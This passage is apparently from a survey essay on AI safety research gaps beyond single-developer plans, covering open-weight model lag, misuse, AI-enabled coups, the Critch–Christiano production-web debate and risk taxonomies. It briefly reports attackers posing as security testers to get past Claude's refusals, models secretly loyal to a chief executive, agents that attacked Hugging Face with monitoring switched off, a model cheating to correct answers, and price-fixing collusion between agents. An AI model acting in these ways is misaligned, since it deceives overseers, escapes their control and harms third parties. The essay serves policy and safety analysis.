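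| AI delegates | Test whether a delegate stays loyal when its developer's interests conflict with its user's | Decide what a delegate may sign or vote on |
| Human oversight | Make the reasons for AI decisions understandable | Protect officials who reject an AI system's advice |
| Sharing income from AI | Trace which income AI systems produce | Design taxes and ownership rules that last when workers have little leverage |

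Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, recommends requiring developers to give other companies deep access to their models for alignment and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Customers could then choose who aligned the model they used, instead of accepting the developer's choices. Lawmakers would have to write the rule, and engineers would have to provide the access without letting anyone steal the models' weights.

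Zvi thinks most of the proposals in Kulveit's paper are worth trying but insufficient. People may use an indicator to detect a problem without knowing how to fix it. Human overseers may not understand what they are approving, and may fear being replaced if they slow things down. Taxing income from AI could become difficult if nearly all income came from it. He would consider asking aligned AI for a solution as a fallback, but warns that people might take irreversible steps first.

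Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people would have time to understand a slow process and better AI to help them. But he thinks waiting could be fatal in a sudden takeover. Duvenaud calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" as a field than research on AI systems that suddenly turn on people.

Waiting makes less sense for the indicators than for the details of a tax system that may not be needed for years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that the decline could be too subtle to notice before people had given up their authority, and suggests looking for it with studies that follow the same systems over time. Those studies need baseline data, such as how often officials overruled their AI advisers in 2026, which researchers can't go back and record later.

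## What if the misused system belongs to someone else?

Misuse involves someone who means harm, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone meaning it. Company plans cover only some misuse, even though much of their content is about testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. Those safeguards work only on models the developer controls, and only against people the developer wants to stop.

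| Who misuses what | What the developer can do | Does a single-developer plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the developer's own model | Train the model to refuse, monitor use, close accounts | Mostly |
| A thief runs a stolen copy of the model | Guard the weights | Up to the theft, but hardly after it |
| Someone misuses another developer's model or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter) | Warn people and help them defend themselves | Barely |
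| The developer's own leaders, or its government, misuse its model | Give other people the power to refuse | Usually not |

### Misuse that the developer can see

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers pretended to be security staff running authorised tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

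A single-developer plan handles this sort of misuse fairly well. Refusals failed, but Anthropic could still monitor how people used its model and cut off those who misused it. It could do this only because Claude ran on servers it controlled. If the group had run downloaded weights on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close.

That alternative has since become much more realistic. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. On simulated corporate networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only after it had exposed the campaign, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

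Stolen weights cause the same problem, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy that someone else is running. A thief also gets the newest capabilities without waiting for open-weight developers to catch up. A plan can make theft less likely by limiting who can access the weights, but a single mistake may be enough for a thief to succeed. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta's Llama model leaked a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers on request.

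### How much time do safeguards buy?

Suppose developer A builds a model with a dangerous capability in January and blocks all misuse of it. A less careful rival offers the same capability in March, and an open-weight model matches it in May. A's safeguards have delayed wide access by two months. If the rival had blocked it too, the delay would have been four months. The general rule is

delay = time until the first source without working safeguards

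so one developer can't lengthen the delay by making its own safeguards stricter once they already work. It would need others to hold back as well, perhaps through the kinds of agreement that developers discussed in 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test was generous because an open-weight model could count as having caught up even if its estimated score was somewhat lower. Requiring a higher score would have raised the average to six months. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release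 their best models.

AISI's July estimate covers only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, the gap was nearly seven months. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it tested on fewer networks than tasks. It also didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, and it warned that the estimate was no basis for predicting whether they would match the large jumps in capability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

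Newer figures don't show a steady trend. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much shorter lag in general capability for Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its developer published the weights on 4 November, the model matched a closed one that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

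The lag also varies between tests of the same model. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on a benchmark of browser vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that benchmark, the lead from the April jump lasted about four months. Barry's index combines many benchmarks, so it is probably a better guide to overall cyber capability.

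A reasonable guess is therefore a lag of about four months for general capability and four to seven months for cyber. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the cyber lag holds, people could be downloading a comparable model between January and April 2027.

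CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Safeguards on those closed models keep the newest capabilities from most attackers each time more capable models appear. Tom Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, went too far when he argued in June that open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. But the safeguards delay attackers by only a few months, which is a short time for a hospital to replace its computer systems.

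### What to do with four months

The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose criminals would do $5 million of damage a month with an AI tool that lacks safeguards, and safeguards delay their access to it by four months. Better defences would also take four months to build, and would then halve the damage.

| | Damage over 24 months |
|---|---|
| No safeguards, no new defences | $120 million |
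| Safeguards only | $100 million |
| New defences only | $70 million |
| Both | $50 million |

Safeguards save $20 million however long the tool stays in use, and the defences save another $2.5 million every month. If defenders started work only after the open-weight release, the total with both would rise from $50 million to $60 million.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates two aims that policymakers often confuse. Tracking the most advanced models at any time is feasible because few organisations can afford to build them. Keeping a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, away from dangerous people gets harder every year, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly after someone first reaches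 it. She compares this second aim to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large garden.

Toner still supports limited delay because it lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. She admits that this may not be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that try to take control.

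Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to turn this into a research list. They distinguish measures that change what AI can do or who can get it, such as refusal training and account bans, from "adaptation", which reduces the harm from AI that people already have. Adaptation can make harmful use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage if it succeeds (remedy). They apply this method to threats including attacks on critical infrastructure. The research questions below are examples.

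| | Measures from Bernardi and colleagues | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists | Can investigators trace an attack to a person when an AI system carried it out? |
| Defence | AI that finds and repairs security flaws | How many repairs reach small hospitals and water companies, and how quickly? |
| Remedy | Backup power and drills for restoring services | How long can a hospital run safely without its computers? |

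None of these measures depends on which model the attacker used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how software projects sometimes publish a repair before users receive it in an update. In October, Epoch researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could use such repairs to work out attacks on the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 per release. Shortening the wait for updates would also protect users whether the attacker used this model, another or none. For biological threats, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, though she stresses that she is not an expert in the field.

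An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that attempts to stop the spread of AI are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Spreading defences makes them more robust but also easier to neglect, because thousands of organisations have to install updates, rather than one company adding safeguards to its model, and there may be nobody responsible for checking that they do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI, which would at least show where its defences were weakest.

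There isn't yet an obvious benchmark for how much of this work is enough. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The right share for AI could be very different, but a similar count of AI safety funding would help anyone checking for gaps.

### Can open-weight models have safeguards?

Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often remove this training cheaply. Some models rarely refuse such requests even when unmodified. The security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It completed three, a record for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests.

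More durable safeguards would have to change the knowledge stored in the model. Bernardi and colleagues say that "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is harder to undo than ordinary refusals. But they warn that removing knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists fighting disease. The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity, because the knowledge used to find a flaw is also needed to repair it.

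Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models, since their developers can't withdraw them later. But a closed developer's plan doesn't require research on safeguards for open weights, so an audit of that plan would probably miss the subject. Public policy can leave the same gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not cover open ones.

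Banning open weights would disadvantage defenders as well as ordinary users. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both points seem right, which suggests that the first users of a new defensive tool should include organisations that are slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it gives society longer to prepare before everyone has access.

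### When the developer's leaders are the danger

Google DeepMind's plan treats misuse as something a user does against the developer's wishes, which excludes misuse that the developer's own leaders want. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that such leaders could use advanced AI to seize a country. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

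A leader might replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help him with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might make the AI systems it sells to a government secretly loyal to its own chief executive. The systems would behave normally until he gave an order. Or a few people might keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into rivals' computers.

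Assuming that the developer is responsible hides this danger because it makes the developer's wishes the standard for good behaviour. A model that does exactly what its developer wants counts as a success under the plan, but it would also be very useful to a plotter who runs the company. Internal review has a similar weakness. OpenAI lets any of several senior leaders veto a training run, which could stop a reckless team but doesn't control what those leaders do with models they already have.

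Measures against ordinary misuse can even make a coup easier. Suppose a company has a model that can break into military networks, and lets only 20 trusted employees use it. Criminals can't get the model, but those 20 people now have a capability that nobody else can match. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse and audit models for secret loyalties. The company could share its model without releasing it publicly, for example by giving access to a parliamentary committee and a separate security agency, with logs that company executives can't alter. Each extra user would still be another possible source of theft or misuse, so somebody has to decide how many users are enough.

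Open-weight models may also limit a plotter's advantage, since others could have similar models within months. But published estimates of that lag compare models that the public can use. A company may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released, and a coup might be over before others catch up.

This argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and even with AI that capable, it's hard to say how many people would have to cooperate. The case for preparing holds even if a coup is unlikely, because several of the remedies are a small burden compared with the harm. Davidson and colleagues ask governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A developer is unlikely to put the second of these in its own plan, since it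 would mean asking a customer to buy from competitors.

### Don't the plans already include some of this?

Some developers' safety plans do look beyond their own systems. DeepMind's plan includes societal readiness, and Bowman's checklist includes Anthropic helping to strengthen defences outside the company. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 show that a developer can also study someone else's model and warn people about it. Company documents even touch on misuse by leaders. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

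These commitments are worth having, and they show that developers think about more than their own customers. They go furthest where a developer has something special to offer, such as early access to a model that can find security flaws, and much less far where others have to do most of the work. Toner's sketch contains seven projects for cyber and biological threats alone, and governments or infrastructure operators would have to lead most of them. An auditor who tracked all seven in a single row called "societal readiness" could mark it as active because one company was repairing open-source software, even if nobody was working on the other six.

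A plan could still produce a better list. For every dangerous capability a developer intends to block, the auditor could ask what defences people will need when a model without safeguards reaches the same level, assuming they have four to seven months to prepare. This would add rows for hospitals, software updates and DNA screening without a completely different method.

It would help less with coups. Anthropic's instruction to Claude protects people only while the company's leaders keep it, because they could train a version without it. An auditor would need to ask whether anyone those leaders can't dismiss could find out about such a version and stop its use.

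## Is it reasonable to plan for one developer first?

There is a good case for starting with one developer and its own systems. A plan that also covered the developer's rivals, other people's models, its customers' governments and its own leaders' ambitions would be very long, and the developer could carry out little of it. Part of the case is about what belongs in a plan, and the rest is about what the whole field should work on.

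### A plan needs someone to carry it out

A plan is only useful to people who can carry it out. Google DeepMind can change how it trains its next model, but it can't change how OpenAI trains one or write a new law, which is roughly why its plan leaves out structural risks. A developer is also easier to hold to a narrow plan. If the company promises to monitor its model and doesn't, outsiders know whom to blame, but no one in particular is responsible for keeping a promise that society will adapt.

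One reply is that a developer controls more than its models, since it can also ask for legislation or let rivals inspect its training runs. Those steps belong in its plan even though they only work if others respond. Some plans may therefore be too narrow even if they only need to cover what the developer controls. But other people still have to do most of the work on harms that arise between developers, so a developer can reasonably leave much of it out of its plan.

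A plan that is reasonable for one developer may not work as a checklist for the whole field. A household's fire plan covers where the extinguisher is and how everyone gets out. It rightly leaves out how many fire engines the town needs, because the household can't buy any. But if the council judged the town's fire safety by reading every household's plan, it could find them all excellent and not notice that the town had no fire station.

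Even if a plan is justifiably narrow, an auditor who uses it as the field's checklist must also assume that the research outside it is unnecessary, can wait, or is already on someone else's list. Most other defences of planning for one developer first are arguments that this research is unnecessary or can wait.

### Alignment as a precondition

If two governments agree to limit their military AI but the systems ignore orders, neither government can keep its promise. Aligning one system with its operators therefore seems to come first.

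Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended giving priority to AI alignment. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If he knew that it would fail completely, he would expect to lose nearly everything. He also said that alignment failure accounts for a minority of the ways humanity could fall short of its potential, though many of the others may have nothing to do with AI.

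The best reply is that even if single-developer safety is a precondition for managing risks that involve many actors, work on those risks can start before it is finished, and the two can be planned together. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in a 2020 report that some research could do harm if it ran ahead of the rest. The *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* explains that solving the problem of one system and one user could speed up deployment into a world of many systems and many users that nobody had prepared for.

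Regulation also depends on earlier research. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) points out that companies can more easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the techniques for meeting it are ten years away rather than one. If research on verifying training limits waited until alignment was solved, regulators would have no practical requirement to impose when they needed one.

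### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch uses a story to argue for looking beyond single systems. Some companies start using AI software that automates management, and because they make decisions faster, the others fall behind. Before long, companies in materials, construction, property and utilities have automated nearly all their jobs and are trading with one another. Critch calls these companies a "production web" because together they can operate without anything from other companies.

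Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

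Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business until stricter ones give in.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues even if someone diverts one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who plays which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a person who wanders off will try to catch up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than stopping one person from going along.

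Critch argues that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company won't be enough, because competition keeps the production web going. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that it makes more sense to look at monopolies, unions and regulation than at what particular firms might do. Critch wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure and to give AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity, and he thought both were arguably necessary.

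### Christiano's objections

Christiano objected mainly that the machines in the story are misaligned. An aligned company would automate just as fast and produce just as much, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to secure electricity. He asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned AI chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting humanity.

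Critch's answer starts with a company whose board meets regularly with its AI chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to carry on. Boards at other companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement.

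Christiano still called that AI misaligned. In his view, a system that keeps people happy with each decision while drifting further from what they want is a standard example of what alignment research should prevent.

Part of the dispute was about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small shortfalls can add up. If each of a million independent decisions has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, at least one will almost certainly cause harm. How much this matters depends on whether people can correct mistakes along the way. Another participant suggested that the real disagreement might be over how hard the meetings are. If a few people can correct the AI in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description fits better.

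They also disagreed about the strength of the competitive pressure. Christiano thought looking after people would cost an AI-run economy very little. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, and estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of

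10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900

so they keep about 69% of their original share.

Critch feared a faster process in which groups that care only about production, in two rival countries, might cooperate with each other better than the countries do, because a simple goal is easier to agree on. Christiano asked how this would work for, say, American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gave its methods away would lose out to one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the cooperation that Critch's scenario depends on. Critch had suggested that monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but aligned companies could make the same deal. The claim that these groups would cooperate better seems to be the weakest part of his scenario.

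### What they still disagreed about

Soon after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expects but alignment is harder. He said every machine in the story was misaligned. One reader found the two stories similar and thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make both stories much less plausible. If so, we can't tell from the stories alone which problem deserves more researchers.

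Critch wanted researchers new to the subject to work on bargaining and cooperation, and said he wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to switch. Christiano thought it was easier to make progress on alignment. He was sceptical of the technical work Critch favoured, including computational social choice, which uses algorithms to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. He considered improving existing institutions one of the most important ways to make the world better, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

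Critch and Christiano also disagreed about when companies release their systems. Critch thought companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better alignment methods mostly lead to earlier releases. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better methods also make the released systems more reliable. The two left this unresolved, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information about companies.

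None of this supports leaving coordination off a safety checklist. Christiano would assign more of the work to institutions and less to computer science than Critch would, but an audit based on either view would need to include coordination.

### Will companies pay for alignment anyway?

Critch expected companies to fund much of the work on single systems, because they need products that do what customers want. In 2020, he scored several research areas on how neglected they had been and would be, with 10 meaning most neglected. He called the scores entirely subjective.

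| Research area | What it studies | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | What people want from an AI system | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | How an AI system reaches its decisions | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents to interact | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | Turning many people's preferences into a decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
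| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their makers to account | 8 | 7 | 5 |

In the 2021 exchange, he said he would change his advice to new researchers if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. They haven't stopped. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all work on alignment and describe it as central to their safety plans.

But Christiano argued that companies might try hard and still fail, as they do in Critch's story. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents from attacking Hugging Face, yet it switched off the monitoring that might have stopped them. Customers will quickly abandon a model that ignores instructions, but they are much less likely to notice one that behaves well until it gets a chance to cheat, so companies have less commercial reason to fix it. UK AISI funds alignment topics that it considers underrated,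 which also suggests that companies underfund parts of the subject.

Critch's forecast for multi-agent reinforcement learning is more surprising, since he expected it to stop being neglected altogether. He thought companies would use it mainly to deploy fleets of interacting machines, and he doubted that the field would pay much more attention to society's needs. That fits Anderson's finding in August 2026 that developers were running large groups of agents but publishing hardly any multi-agent evaluations. Anthropic's experiments on groups of Claude models are an exception. A better test of Critch's claim would compare what companies spend on each kind of research, but they generally don't publish those figures.

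### Could aligned AI solve coordination?

If people had capable AI systems aligned with them, they could ask those systems to work out treaties, detect cheating and design better ways to cooperate. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the exchange, suggested that even AI systems that were bad at cooperating could design ones that were good at it. She added that researchers still needed to understand the question much better.

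Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, put the case more strongly. He argued that AI advisers aligned with the leaders of the major powers would tell them that an unregulated race might kill them all. These powers are few enough to make a deal and rich enough to accept a large cost, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

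One participant replied with a scenario in which well-meaning AI systems help start a war. Two governments rely on AI for military decisions, and the systems are honest but not very good at bargaining. Each system threatens automatic retaliation and sincerely advises its government that this is the safest strategy. Something triggers the retaliation, and the fighting moves too fast for people to stop it.

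Shulman answered that AI powerful enough to be given such a role should be able to predict the danger. But leaders may assume that AI that outperforms people at most tasks is also good at avoiding wars. Checking this would require testing how such systems bargain with each other, which is multi-agent safety research. A government that plans to leave coordination to AI therefore needs some of that research first.

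Aligned AI may also arrive too late for the most important agreements. Shulman himself thought the bigger coordination problems come earlier, between the people developing AI. If a race leads a company to skip the work needed to make its first powerful system safe, the company won't have an aligned system to ask for help. Critch adds that leaving questions about social choice to future AI would make people less able to judge whether its answers were reasonable.

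### How far ahead is the leader?

If one developer were two years ahead of everyone else, its safety plan would almost be a plan for the whole world. During those two years, no rival could build a system as dangerous, and the leader would have time to be careful.

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures count models, and the leading developer changed less often because a company stays ahead when its new model overtakes its old one.

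The leads were also small. The table gives each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data from June 2026. The last column converts the gap into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that the best models have improved by 15 points a year since April 2024.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Approximate time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
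| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied, because the uncertainty in each score was many times larger than the gap between their scores. The lag times are rough estimates. For open-weight models, Epoch AI found that an average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of four months, but at a rate of 15 points a year, the same gap would equal more than six months. The data also predate GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, and they can't show how far ahead a company might be with a model it hasn't released.

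The evidence for a lead is stronger for countries than for individual developers. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months. A plan shared by the leading American developers might therefore cover the most capable models for several months, but the developers would have to coordinate to agree on it.

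A short lead could matter more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. At 15 points a year, a seven-week lead is about 2 points. If progress became ten times faster, it would be about 20, roughly the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 14 months earlier. A leader might do a lot with that advantage. But the lead changes so often that nobody can be confident which developer will have it at the crucial moment, so several would need good plans. Seven weeks is also much less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted for alignment work.

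Even a secure lead would reduce only the danger from rivals. Critch expects strong economic and political pressure on developers to sell the capabilities of powerful aligned AI instead of hoarding them. The customers' AI agents would then deal with one another, and the customers could still replace workers with AI. A bigger lead would also make the developer's own leaders more dangerous if they wanted to seize power.

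### When cooperation research backfires

Critch gives one of the better reasons to be wary of multi-agent research. He rated multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for reducing existential risk, because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of machines that might endanger society. He thought the most promising work teaches independently trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, but even that could help machines collude and gradually displace people. Anthropic's price-fixing agents show how readily AI systems can cooperate at someone else's expense.

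This is a reason to choose research projects carefully within the area. Teaching agents to make better deals could help them form a cartel, but a test that detects secret price-fixing mostly helps people trying to stop cartels. Critch gave accountability 8 out of 10 and computational social choice 7, and both deal with the interests of many people. He also thinks progress on alignment can do harm by bringing powerful systems into use sooner. Avoiding every area with a possible harmful use would therefore rule out much of single-system research too.

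An auditor could list "detecting collusion" and "training agents to cooperate" separately. If experts judged the training too dangerous to expand, the auditor could record that decision and the reason for it. A funder could then support work on detection, knowing that the shortage of cooperation training was deliberate.

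## What do audits that start from a risk taxonomy find?

A taxonomy-based audit takes its list of topics from a classification of risks or research areas. The classification can include areas that nobody intends to work on, so the list can include topics that every developer's plan leaves out. Whether it does depends on how people drew up the classification. For example, if the list has no place for interacting AI systems, an auditor can't use it to separate "detecting collusion" from "training agents to cooperate".

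### Two questions and four cells

Critch and Krueger's 2020 report sorts problems by how many people or organisations are giving AI a task and how many AI systems are carrying it out. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or organisation | A company's coding assistant deletes files the company wanted to keep | A company's purchasing agents each stay within their limits but overspend together |
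| Several people or organisations | A school's timetabling system has to serve teachers, parents and bus drivers who want different things | Rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high |

A plan for one developer's model is mostly about the top-left cell. It can extend to the top-right cell, as when OpenAI tested teams of its own agents. The four cells cover every case because "one" and "several" are the only possible answers, so an auditor who uses this scheme has to fill in each cell or leave it visibly blank.

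The scheme is less useful for distinguishing problems within a cell. Price-fixing shops, Critch's production web and two navies with automated weapons all belong in the bottom-right cell, and an auditor could easily treat them as a single item. The scheme also sorts problems by who gives AI its tasks, not by who gets hurt. A criminal with an obedient open-weight model counts as one person with one AI system, and the system is doing what the criminal wants. The auditor would have to ask about the victims before adding defences for hospitals to the list.

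### A list made from other people's lists

Peter Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository from published risk frameworks instead of from two abstract questions. They extracted the risks in each framework and grouped them. When Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the repository for an expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

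| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Cyberattacks, fraud |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance on AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | Competitive dynamics, power centralisation |
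| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Misalignment, multi-agent risks |

Google DeepMind's plan would count much of the socioeconomic domain as structural risk and leave it out. An auditor who starts from the repository has six rows for that domain. One of them, competitive dynamics, covers developers or states that race for advantage and release unsafe systems as a result.

But the repository's first version, from August 2024, also lacked a row for multi-agent risks among its 23 subdomains. That row existed by September 2025, when Saeri and colleagues began their survey. The most likely explanation is that Slattery and colleagues built the repository from published frameworks, so it could gain a category only after other people had written about it. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy of multi-agent risks came out in 2025. An auditor who relied on the first version could have missed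 multi-agent safety as easily as one who relied on a company's plan. Critch and Krueger's scheme had included a place for it since 2020.

Gradual disempowerment raises a different problem, because the taxonomy splits it into separate rows for power centralisation, unemployment and loss of human agency, which don't all belong to the same domain. Slattery and colleagues also put each risk only in the subdomain that fitted it best. An auditor could find research under each row and mark them all as active, even if nobody was studying how unemployment might cause people to lose political influence.

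### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, with Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up 11 categories after consulting experts and reading earlier agendas and taxonomies, including Critch and Krueger's. They then searched the companies' websites and looked for papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each of the 80 papers in the category that fitted it best.

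| Category | What the research does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improves training based on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Works out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Makes models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measures and reduces attempts to gain power | 3 |
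| Honest AI | Gets models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Looks for safer alternatives to current methods | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Builds misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduces harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Keeps a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 |

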